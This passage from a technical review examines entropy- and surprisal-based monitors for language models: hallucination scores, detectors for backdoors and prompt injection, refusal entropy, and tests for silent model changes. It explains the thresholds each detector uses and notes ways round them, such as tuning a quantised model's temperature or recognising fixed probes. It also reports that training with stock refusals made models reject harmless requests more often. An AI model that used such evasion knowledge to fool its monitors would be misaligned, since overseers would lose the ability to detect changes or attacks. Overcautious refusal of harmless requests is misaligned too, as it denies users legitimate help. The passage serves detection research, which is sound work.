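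A classifier can estimate a group's accuracy well without predicting well which answers are right. If it gives every answer in a group a 70 per cent chance of being right, and 70 per cent are, the group estimate is perfect but the AUROC within the group is 0.5. In the experiments, the error in a benchmark's estimated accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right from wrong answers within that benchmark. Entropy can therefore help an operator notice that a model does badly on physics questions, even if it can't be used to identify which physics answers are wrong.

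The choice of training data mattered more than the method. The median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark, depending on the model, and 6 to 16 points with four. A much simpler rule, a single threshold on an answer's maximum entropy, had a median error of 8 points across all the training sets, compared with 13 for the classifier with the settings used above.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried the method on real chatbot requests, using another language model's scores instead of marking answers right or wrong. They grouped the requests into 11 categories and predicted each category's average score from the other ten. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four of the nine models, and between −0.22 and 0.54 for the other five. Length explained little of this. For Phi-3.5-mini, the entropy summary had a correlation of 0.91 and length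 alone had 0.13. Total entropy was one of the best signals on the science and mathematics problems, but here its correlation for Phi-3.5-mini was only 0.14, while mean entropy reached 0.91. A level statistic that works for one kind of task can fail on another, so level statistics need checking for each use, as trend statistics do.

### Combining the mean with the maximum

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, proposed another score that ignores order. Their Calibrated Entropy Score first collects the token entropies from a set of reference answers, ideally ones known to be correct. Let F(h) be the share of those tokens with an entropy of h or less. The score for a new answer is

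CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

If 70 per cent of reference tokens have entropy no higher than the new answer's mean, and 98 per cent have entropy no higher than its maximum, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83. High scores suggest a false answer. Uncertainty throughout the answer raises the mean, while a single very uncertain token is enough to raise the maximum.

The researchers tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each combination. CES did only slightly better than mean entropy, and not in every case. These are some of the AUROCs on the two sets of mathematics problems.

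| Model | Problems | CES | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 0.685 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3 8B | SVAMP | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o mini | SVAMP | 0.692 | 0.694 |

Every difference is smaller than the reported standard deviations, which range from 0.03 to 0.06. Villani and colleagues built the reference and measured performance on the same 500 answers, so the scores for new answers could be a little lower. The version in the table doesn't need labels showing which reference answers are correct, and it did about as well as the version that does.

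The paper argues that the shape of the entropy distribution contains information beyond its mean. Entropies from wrong and correct answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, and in all 80 after the researchers subtracted the mean from each group. It is odd that removing a difference made more comparisons significant, and the subtraction itself may be the cause. Suppose that 60 per cent of tokens in both groups have an entropy of zero, and that the means are 0.30 and 0.35 nats. Subtracting the means moves those tokens to −0.30 in one group and −0.35 in the other, so a spike that both distributions shared becomes a large difference in "shape". The small gains from adding the maximum are better evidence, and they suggest that shape adds little information.

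### Long, confident and wrong

Agents are a harder case because a tool's output interrupts the model's own text. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models running alone with the same models running inside three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The team computed token entropy for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of very hard exam questions.

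Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. A falling trend at that point may show only that the model has something definite to work with, such as a number to copy or an error message to explain. Yang and colleagues found that surprising feedback can raise entropy instead. The slope after a tool call therefore depends on what the tool returned, and a monitor would need to compare it with slopes after similar results.

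Some wrong attempts were long and had low average entropy, both when models ran alone and when they ran in the OpenCode harness. An alarm for high or rising entropy would miss them. Length can still help identify such attempts. When Gemma worked on the exam questions in the OpenClaw harness, the longest tenth of attempts used 62.2 per cent of all output tokens and produced no correct answers.

The entropies are approximate because Zhou and colleagues had probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each step, which they rescaled to add up to one. Cutting Jurafsky and Martin's four-token distribution to its top two tokens and rescaling would lower its entropy from 1.21 to 0.68 nats. The error is usually small when more tokens are kept, but it is largest when the model is very uncertain, so rescaling can make a rise in entropy look smaller than it is.

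A single long attempt can also distort an average. In one group of 75 wrong attempts, tool use made up 61.0 per cent of all steps combined, but all the tool calls came from one attempt. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the share for each attempt and averaged those shares, the result was 1.3 per cent. Entropy curves that pool tokens from many answers carry the same risk, and averaging within each answer first would avoid it.

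## Does output entropy reveal backdoors and unsafe responses?

Unusually low entropy can be a sign that an attacker has made a model produce a fixed piece of text. Two detectors look for this pattern. Both caught most attacks in tests, but they also react to harmless text that a model can predict almost perfectly. Refusals also had lower entropy than harmful answers, though this may have more to do with wording than with safety.

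### Why a fixed output has low entropy

Training raises the probability of the tokens in the training examples. Ordinary answers differ from one another, so several continuations usually remain plausible. A backdoor often has a single output, which the model sees many times in training. In an example from *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model sees the backdoor's output 3,000 times and each ordinary answer three times. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that a few hundred repetitions are enough for a model to reproduce a text very reliably. Once the model begins the backdoor's output, each token is almost certain given the ones before it, so entropy falls close to zero and stays there until the output ends.

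Prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads, can have the same effect. If the instruction is to output particular words, the model only has to copy them. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy during both kinds of attack and found that it mostly stayed below 0.01 nats while the model produced the fixed text. Entropy also reached zero in ordinary replies, but it rarely stayed there for many tokens.

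### ConfGuard counts confident tokens

ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step. It raises an alarm when this probability is above 0.99 for 11 steps in a row. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a top probability above 0.99 means an entropy below about 0.17 nats.

Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with five kinds of trigger in three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and one set of general chat requests (UltraChat). They tried three fixed outputs, and the table gives results for one of them, averaged over the five triggers. The detection rate covers only replies that contained the whole output.

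| Model | Test set | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SIQA | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraChat | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SIQA | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraChat | 98.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 94.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | SIQA | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | UltraChat | 99.7% | 3.8% |
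| DeepSeek 7B | CommonsenseQA | 97.7% | 8.7% |

Detection rates were consistently high, but false positive rates ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across the combinations of model, test set, trigger and output. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen produced many false positives on CommonsenseQA because its training data already included similar questions, which would make it very confident about ordinary answers too.

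The test replies stopped at 50 tokens, and longer ones would probably raise more false alarms. If every 50 tokens carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, Llama's false positive rate on UltraChat would rise from 5.3 per cent to about 42 per cent for a 500-token reply.

Wang and colleagues also tried a level test, which flags a window when its average surprisal is low enough, with an equivalent threshold. On Llama, its average false positive rates were 5.2 per cent on SIQA, 11.3 per cent on UltraChat and 12.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA, all higher than ConfGuard's. But if every token in a run passes the threshold, the run's average does too, so the level test should raise at least as many alarms. The higher rates therefore don't prove that counting is the better method. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until both tests had the same false positive rate.

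### DualSentinel adds a second check

DualSentinel uses the 20 most likely tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes the entropy. It then takes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the last five entropies and checks two conditions:

- the mean is low, with μ_t ≤ 0.01;
- the mean is stable, with |μ_t − μ_{t−1}| ≤ σ_{t−1}.

The first check flags a reply if both conditions hold for six steps in a row, or if the reply ends during a shorter stretch that meets them.

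DualSentinel then stops the reply and runs the prompt again, with an added instruction to reword the request instead of carrying it out. An ordinary reply should change completely, and its low-entropy stretch should disappear. A backdoor trigger or injected instruction is still in the prompt and should produce the same fixed text. DualSentinel raises an alarm only if the second run also has a low-entropy stretch.

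The stability condition is a trend statistic in disguise. Each step adds one entropy to the window and drops another, so

μ_t − μ_{t−1} = (H_t − H_{t−5}) / 5

This is the slope of a line through two points five tokens apart. DualSentinel requires this slope to be small, whereas a large one triggers a slope alarm. Ordinary entropies would meet DualSentinel's requirement at about 98 per cent of steps if they were independent and followed a bell curve, so detection probably depends mostly on the low mean.

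Pang and colleagues tested backdoors and prompt injections on four open models from the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The prompts were everyday instructions or news articles to summarise. They also ran ConfGuard on the same cases.

| Prompts | Models | ConfGuard detection | ConfGuard false positives | DualSentinel detection | DualSentinel false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Llama 2 | 98.4% | 32.9% | 96.7% | 13.2% |
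| Instructions | Qwen2.5 | 98.0% | 17.5% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| News articles | Llama 2 | 99.8% | 22.2% | 96.5% | 5.5% |
| News articles | Qwen2.5 | 99.7% | 16.4% | 99.5% | 4.0% |

DualSentinel had far fewer false positives and a slightly lower detection rate. Much of the drop in false positives comes from the second check. In a separate comparison, the first check alone had a false positive rate above 14 per cent, and adding the second at least halved it. Most of these results still don't fit the abstract's description of "near-zero false positives". The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o fit it better, with a rate of zero on news articles but 4.8 per cent on instructions.

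The two detectors differed most on very short outputs. ConfGuard caught almost none of them because they contained fewer than 11 tokens, while DualSentinel caught 92 per cent. DualSentinel's rule for replies that end early probably explains the difference, because its main rule requires a run of ten tokens (six successive five-token windows), nearly as long as the run ConfGuard requires.

### What a slope does during a low-entropy run

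A slope is poorly suited to this kind of anomaly. In the invented series below, entropy is ordinary for five tokens (1.2, 0.6, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.3 nats), stays at 0.005 for 12 tokens of fixed text, and then returns to ordinary values (1.1, 0.7, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2). The mean and slope cover the last five tokens, and the run length counts consecutive tokens with entropy below 0.05.

| Token | Mean entropy (nats) | Slope (nats per token) | Run length |
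|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.74 | −0.39 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 5 |
| 13 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 11 |
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 22 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 0 |

The slope changes only at the edges of the run, as it does after any sudden jump. In the middle it is zero, almost the same as in the ordinary text at tokens 5 and 22. The mean stays low throughout, and the run length keeps growing. DualSentinel's first check would flag this series at token 15 and ConfGuard at token 16.

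A longer window doesn't solve the problem. If 12 low-entropy tokens sit exactly in the middle of a 50-token window, they lower both halves of the fitted line equally, so its slope stays at zero on average. A run-length or level test suits this anomaly better.

### Harmless text that looks the same

Low entropy shows that the next words are predictable, but not why. Pang and colleagues found harmless low-entropy stretches in common phrases and idioms, and they attribute many of ConfGuard's false alarms to simple factual questions. Famous quotations, legal boilerplate, licence notices in source files, and code copied from the prompt could also have low entropy. So could the output of a model stuck in a repetition loop, which is a different fault from a backdoor.

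To check whether familiar text caused false alarms, Wang and colleagues tested Llama on examples from its fine-tuning data. Average false positive rates were between 0.6 and 9 per cent, much like those for new examples. But the model had seen each example only a few times. A well-known poem or software licence may appear thousands of times in a model's original training data, so this test provides little evidence about such text.

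DualSentinel's second check should clear many of these cases. If a user asks for a famous speech, a model told to reword the request will write a new sentence instead of reciting the speech. The check helps less when an operator legitimately requires fixed wording. For example, a bank might instruct its chatbot to end every reply with the same disclaimer, which could produce a low-entropy stretch in both runs.

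Genuine refusals could also pass both checks, because a model may refuse to reword a harmful request as well as to answer it. One of the fixed outputs in Pang and colleagues' tests was a polite refusal. To distinguish this output from a genuine refusal, a monitor would have to determine whether the request warranted one. Everyday instructions and news articles probably contain few harmful requests, so the published false positive rates don't show how often genuine refusals would pass both checks.

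Results from single replies may not carry over to agents. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *BackdoorAgent* that differences in token probabilities were small and inconsistent in multi-step agents, even when a backdoor controlled their behaviour. This may be because the backdoor's effects came late and were mixed with ordinary steps.

### Do refusals have lower entropy because they are safe?

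*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the mean token entropy of refusals and harmful answers over 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Refusals had lower entropy in all four models. The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which equals the detection rate minus the false positive rate at the best single threshold.

| Model | Refusals (nats) | Harmful answers (nats) | Gap (nats) | Best detection rate minus false positive rate |
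|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.476 |

The entropy gaps between harmful answers and refusals are large, but the two groups overlap too much for a reliable alarm. On Llama 3.2 3B, a threshold that caught 60 per cent of harmful answers would also flag at least 30 per cent of refusals. The comparison also leaves out ordinary helpful answers, which make up most of what a deployed model writes. If their entropy resembles that of harmful answers, a high-entropy alarm would constantly flag harmless text.

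Shen and colleagues argue that the gap shows models "know" when to refuse. Formulaic wording is a simpler explanation, and their own account supports it by attributing the low entropy to refusal templates learned in training. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report that when Qwen2.5 7B always chose its most likely token, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench requests began with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I".

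In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained copies of the same base model to turn down harmful requests. One copy learned from responses with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and another from the explanations alone. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of wording. The copy trained with the stock refusal had lower entropy at the first token of its replies, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sounded risky.

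The copy trained with the stock refusal, which had lower entropy, refused more readily and was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, both copies complied with only 2 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench. But the copy trained with the stock refusal properly answered 39 per cent of the harmless, risky-sounding requests in one test set, compared with 71 per cent for the other copy.

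Reply length probably affects average entropy too. The refusals that Shen and colleagues print are one or two sentences long, while the harmful answers run to several paragraphs. If every reply, safe or harmful, had an entropy of 0.1 nats at each of its first 12 tokens and 1.2 nats at each token after that, a 24-token refusal would average 0.65 nats and a 300-token answer 1.16. The gap of 0.51 nats is well within the reported range, even though the two replies have the same entropy at every position they both reach.

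Length can't fully explain the difference, because Shen and colleagues also plotted entropy by token position and found that refusals had lower entropy from the start. The gap persisted through the reply, so it is mainly a difference in level, which a slope would miss. Comparing refusals with harmless replies that are equally short and formulaic would show whether length and style together explain the gap.

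Shen and colleagues' training results also suggest that low entropy is a sign of refusal more than of safety. They rewarded models for low-entropy replies to prompts from a safety dataset, without labelling any reply as safe or harmful. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 99.1 per cent of jailbreak attempts, up from 84.3 per cent. But when training went on too long, models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

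## How can a change of topic be told apart from a change in the model?

Refusals, licence notices, famous quotations and changes of subject can all lower a model's entropy when nothing is wrong with the model. Domain shift is a change in the subject, genre, language or format of the text while the model stays the same. It is probably the main source of false alarms for a monitor of entropy or surprisal, because users often change the subject.

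### Four situations, one slope

The prompts and the model can each stay the same or change, which gives four combinations.

| | Same model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of prompt** | Ordinary noise | A real change, and the entropy shift comes from the model |
| **New kind of prompt** | Domain shift, so an alarm would be false | Both causes at once, which may add up or cancel out |

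Suppose that a model's replies average 1.1 nats of entropy per token in prose and 0.4 in code (these numbers are invented). A user asks for an essay and then for a Python script, so entropy drops by 0.7 nats where the script begins. Another user asks for two essays, but after the first, the provider swaps in a faulty version of the model that writes formulaic prose averaging 0.4 nats per token, so entropy drops by the same amount.

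With the drop in the middle of a 200-token window, the expected slope is −0.00525 nats per token for both the script and the fault. That is 2.9 standard errors if the noise is the same as in the earlier illustrations. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off about 80 per cent of the time for either, and the AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5. If a user moved to code just as a different fault raised entropy by 0.7 nats, the slope would stay near zero and the alarm would miss the fault.

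Topic switches are also far more common than model changes. Suppose that, out of 10,000 conversations, 500 contain a topic switch like this one and one spans a model change. The alarm would then flag about 400 topic switches and at most one model change.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) shows that a change of topic can easily set off a signal of this kind. Its experiment inserted topic changes, contradictions and non sequiturs into long conversations with three chatbots. Token statistics that measure how strongly successive turns depend on each other flagged all nine topic changes, as well as every contradiction and non sequitur. The paper counts these detections as successes, but the nine topic changes would be false alarms for a monitor meant to detect changes in the model. With only nine trials, the true rate of flagging topic changes could be as low as two-thirds.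 *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of monitoring failures, puts silent updates by a provider and drift in users' inputs in the same class and lists the same warning signs for both, such as the length of replies and their similarity to earlier ones.

Real prompts vary a lot by period and place. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used Mauve, the similarity measure from the work on stable entropy, which is close to 1 for two samples of the same kind of text. The score was 0.96 between random samples of prompts, 0.54 between prompts from different periods, and 0.05 between prompts from different cities or states.

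Perplexity barely changed under these shifts. The researchers suspect this is because a model's original training already covers so many kinds of text. A shift in the mix of requests may therefore have little effect on an average over many users. But a monitor of one conversation doesn't average over users, so a switch from prose to code can still stand out. An operator also can't rely on perplexity to detect domain shift and discount it.

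### When the domain decides the result

Research on detecting training data shows that domain can largely determine a test's result. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) examined the assumption that a model gives lower perplexity to texts it saw in training. They used up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from each source, so that both groups had the same domain. The table gives some of their results for perplexity over the first 200 tokens.

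| Source of texts | Model | Mean perplexity, seen | Mean perplexity, unseen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subtitles | Pythia 6.9B | 13.2 | 12.7 | 0.496 |
| arXiv papers | Pythia 6.9B | 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.509 |
| Proofs in the Coq language | OLMo 2 7B | 10.5 | 9.9 | 0.485 |
| Proofs in the Isabelle language | OLMo 2 7B | 8.4 | 9.2 | 0.516 |
| A medical dataset | BioMistral-NLU 7B | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.994 |

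The texts in the first four rows came from the models' original training data, and perplexity did no better than chance on them. The medical texts came from fine-tuning data, where perplexity sometimes worked very well, though it reached only 0.589 on another medical dataset with the same model.

The researchers then took the seen texts from one domain and the unseen texts from another. The AUROC was high when the unseen texts came from the domain with higher perplexity, and low when they came from the one with lower perplexity. The method would probably appear to work if seen arXiv papers were compared with unseen subtitles, but would look worse than chance if the subtitles were seen and the papers unseen. Neither result would be good evidence of whether the model had seen the texts.

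A study of entropy alarms can go wrong the same way if its normal cases are essays and its anomalous cases are, for example, programming tasks given to a faulty model. Both groups need to come from the same domain.

### Language, format, temperature and model

Switching languages can change surprisal per token because the tokenizer may split words into more or fewer tokens. Suppose a word and its translation each have a total surprisal of 6 nats. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the translation into four, the averages are 3 and 1.5 nats per token, though both words are equally hard to predict.

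Format affects entropy and surprisal because brackets, column separators and repeated field names are easy to predict. Format also changes over time. When Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompt pairs, the later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more explicit formatting instructions.

Temperature affects entropy directly if the software applies temperature before computing entropy. For Jurafsky and Martin's four-token distribution, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts entropy from 1.21 to 0.94 nats. Temperature also changes which tokens the model picks, and so the context for all later tokens.

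Differences between models can be far larger. In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy as four models worked through problems. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy at the last step was about 0.0002 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.001 for Qwen3-32B, 0.09 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.31 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A fixed threshold of 0.1 nats would flag only the Llama model. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B ended at 0.66 nats, about 600 times its value at temperature 0.6.

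These figures seem to describe single tokens in single answers, so they probably exaggerate the differences in typical entropy. But the full curves also differed widely in scale and variability, and the baseline drifted within each answer. Mu and colleagues conclude that a fixed threshold would rarely trigger on some models and constantly on others.

### Sending the same prompt every time

The simplest way to rule out a change of topic is to keep the prompt fixed. Chauvin and colleagues track a model by repeatedly sending it the letter "x" and asking for one token. The interface returns log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, and the test compares two batches of responses, for example ten from last month and ten from today.

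For each token i, the test averages the log-probability in the old batch (a_i) and in the new one (b_i). If a response doesn't include a particular token, the test fills in the lowest log-probability which that response did include. The size of the change is then

Δ = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of different tokens. Suppose that two tokens averaged −0.10 and −2.60 in the old batch and −0.16 and −2.30 in the new one. The differences are 0.06 and 0.30, so Δ is 0.18 nats.

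To see whether chance could produce this, the test repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recomputes Δ each time. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of at least 0.18, the p-value is 0.008. The test allows for the small fluctuations an unchanged model shows from one request to the next.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the test can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of a model, made by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They compared their test with one that scores answers to 100 algebra questions and one that compares the text of longer replies. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

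| Method | AUROC (95 per cent interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Text of longer replies | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive to small changes. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000. For reliable detection, one weight in 16 had to be removed when using the algebra questions, and half when comparing replies. All three methods were less effective at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. After one step on the smallest Qwen model, the change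 from LoRA was about 3,000 times smaller than the change from ordinary fine-tuning.

The team then monitored 189 live endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes, so the false positive rate is unknown. The live monitor compared each 24-hour window with the one next to it. This method suits abrupt changes, but a drift of 0.01 nats a day would produce a difference of only 0.01 nats between windows, however long it lasted. Comparing each day's responses with a permanent reference batch would avoid this problem.

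A fixed probe rules out a change of topic, but it doesn't measure users' conversations. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the probe, or a change that affects only later tokens, such as a push towards shorter replies. A dishonest provider could recognise the probe and send it to the old model. The test also doesn't show whether the model has changed or only the hardware and software that run it.

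A change in the model doesn't move entropy in a predictable direction. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned three models on a series of tasks and measured their entropy on a fixed set of texts. Entropy rose by as much as 1.54 in Gemma but mostly fell in Qwen and Llama. An alarm triggered only by a rise, or only by a fall, would therefore miss some changes in the model even if the prompts stayed the same.

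### Probes that need no log-probabilities

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without them by using prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. If the tokens' raw scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the higher-scoring token is chosen over the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). Suppose a tiny change in the model moves d from 0 to 0.05. That probability rises from 0.500 to only 0.512 at temperature 1, but to 0.993 at temperature 0.01, where the other token goes from appearing half the time to almost never appearing.

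To find such prompts, the method sends many short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give different answers. It later resends them and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method had an AUROC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The best alternative that also used only text had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost.

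The researchers monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and identified 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The search found at least one suitable prompt for only 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints tried.

### Scoring replies with a reference model

A trusted copy of the model can assess ordinary conversations, which fixed probes can't. Given the same prompt and reply, the copy computes the surprisal of each token in the reply. The average surprisal still depends on the topic, so it has to be compared with the average for replies the copy itself would write to that prompt.

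Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, control for topic by comparing replies to the same prompt, using 100 prompts per test. For each prompt, they get one reply from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model, score them all with the copy, and note where the service's reply ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, whatever the prompt's topic. Too many ranks near one end or the middle suggest a different model. The score is based on each token's position in the copy's list of likely tokens. It separated models better than surprisal or entropy did.

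To measure sensitivity, they increased the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that couldn't distinguish the altered model from the original would score about 0.05, its intended false positive rate. Scores for hidden jailbreak instructions were between 0.86 and 0.90. The table shows results for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save money.

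| Model and precision | Chat | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.136 | 0.297 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.593 | 0.532 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.462 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.093 | 0.253 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.059 |

Ranking replies within each prompt should stop the topic from causing false alarms, but the topic still affects how many real changes the test detects. For the 4-bit Gemma model, the score on code was about a third of the score on chat. The test could not detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral on any of the three topics.

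Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared plain surprisal under a trusted copy of the model with a stricter test, in which the copy uses the provider's random seed and so should pick almost exactly the same tokens. The seeded test detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, while plain surprisal needed roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some changes.

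When Qwen3-30B ran at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, average surprisal could reliably separate this small change from harmless differences between types of hardware, but the seed-based test couldn't. However, detection by average surprisal was easy to evade. It fell almost to chance when the researchers adjusted a quantised model's temperature until its average surprisal matched the original model's.

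Reference scoring requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can use it only for models with open weights. It also detects only differences from the copy. If a jailbreak works on the original model, the copy will give the harmful reply a normal score.

### Baselines by domain and rolling baselines

An operator without a reference copy can keep a separate baseline for each domain. In the invented example, an entropy of 0.4 nats would be normal for the script but 0.7 nats below the prose baseline for the faulty essay. This works well if the monitor can label the domain correctly, but it has no baseline for new kinds of request, and replies that mix prose with code don't fit neatly into either domain. Each baseline is also built from less data than a single overall one and will go out of date as users change what they ask for.

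A rolling baseline needs no labels. Mu and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation of entropy over the previous 25 tokens, and flag the next token if its entropy is more than four standard deviations above that mean. Their system then pauses to adjust the model's prediction before choosing the token. This improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but they didn't test whether the rule detects changes in the model.

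The rule adapts to any model or topic within 25 tokens, so it adapts to faults just as quickly. If entropy rises steadily by 0.001 nats per token, the mean of the previous 25 tokens lags by 13 tokens, and the current value exceeds it by only 0.013 nats on average. After 2,000 tokens, entropy has risen by 2 nats, but the gap is still 0.013 nats. A sudden fault can stand out only until faulty tokens fill the window. A rolling baseline can also still cause a false alarm when the topic changes.

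### Surprisal minus entropy

Subtracting entropy from surprisal is another way to remove the effect of topic. When a model samples text at temperature 1 and scores that text itself, the expected difference is zero at every token, whether the text is a poem, a contract or code. The expected slope of a line fitted to the difference is therefore also zero, so this method doesn't need a baseline by position.

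The amount of noise still depends on the topic, because surprisal varies more when many tokens are plausible. The next-token distribution also gives the size of this noise. The variance of the difference at position t is

V_t = Σ_v p_t(v) (ln p_t(v))² − H_t²

Dividing the sum of the differences by √(Σ V_t) gives a score with a standard deviation of about 1 for healthy text on any subject. For the four-token distribution, V is 0.28.

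The difference between surprisal and entropy can reveal altered sampling. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and led to Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. If a similar bug always blocked "all" in the four-token example, the other three tokens would share its probability. Expected surprisal would rise to 1.52 nats while the computed entropy stayed at 1.21. That 0.31-nat gap would be nearly six standard errors after 100 tokens. Many services deliberately use a lower temperature, which pushes the difference below zero, or cut off unlikely tokens. To avoid flagging these normal settings, the monitor should compute both quantities from the distribution the service samples from.

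Inserted text also stands out when entropy is subtracted from surprisal. If the entropy is only 1 nat before a fragment of an adversarial suffix, and the fragment has a surprisal of 9 nats, the difference is 8 nats.

This measure cannot detect a changed model that scores its own output. Suppose a fault turns the four probabilities into 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Entropy falls from 1.21 to 0.17 nats, but expected surprisal falls by the same amount, so the expected difference is still zero. If the original model scored the faulty model's text, expected surprisal would be 0.85 nats and entropy 1.21, so surprisal minus entropy would be −0.36. The measure therefore needs a copy of the original model to detect the change, and even then a provider could probably hide it by adjusting the temperature.

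The rule of zero also doesn't apply to text that people write. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, the forum post that explained the falling line in prompt perplexity, proposes using the difference to detect adversarial suffixes and calls it "surprise-surprise". The post scales the difference using the size of the vocabulary, apparently by dividing by its logarithm. This is meant to give ordinary tokens a score of about 0 and bizarre ones about 1.

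With GPT-2, tokens in the harmful requests typically scored around −0.2, and tokens in the suffixes around 0.5. If the scaling is by the logarithm, these scores correspond to about −2.2 and 5.4 nats. The separation looks clear, but even the requests weren't centred on zero. The post gives no AUROC or false positive rate, and it compares only the two parts of attack prompts, not harmless prompts on various topics. Its author calls for validation on other models and in other contexts.

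### A test protocol for a slope alarm

A fair test of a slope alarm would have to include all four situations in the table at the start. It could work like this:

1. **Match the prompts.** Write pairs of requests, some on one topic and some that switch topic between the first request and the second. Run each pair twice, once with the same model throughout and once with an altered model for the second reply. Cut the replies to equal lengths, so that length can't give the answer away.
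2. **Use topic changes as negative cases.** Include moves from prose to code, from English to another language and from free text to tables, all with the model unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues also count different types of hardware as normal, which makes sense here too.
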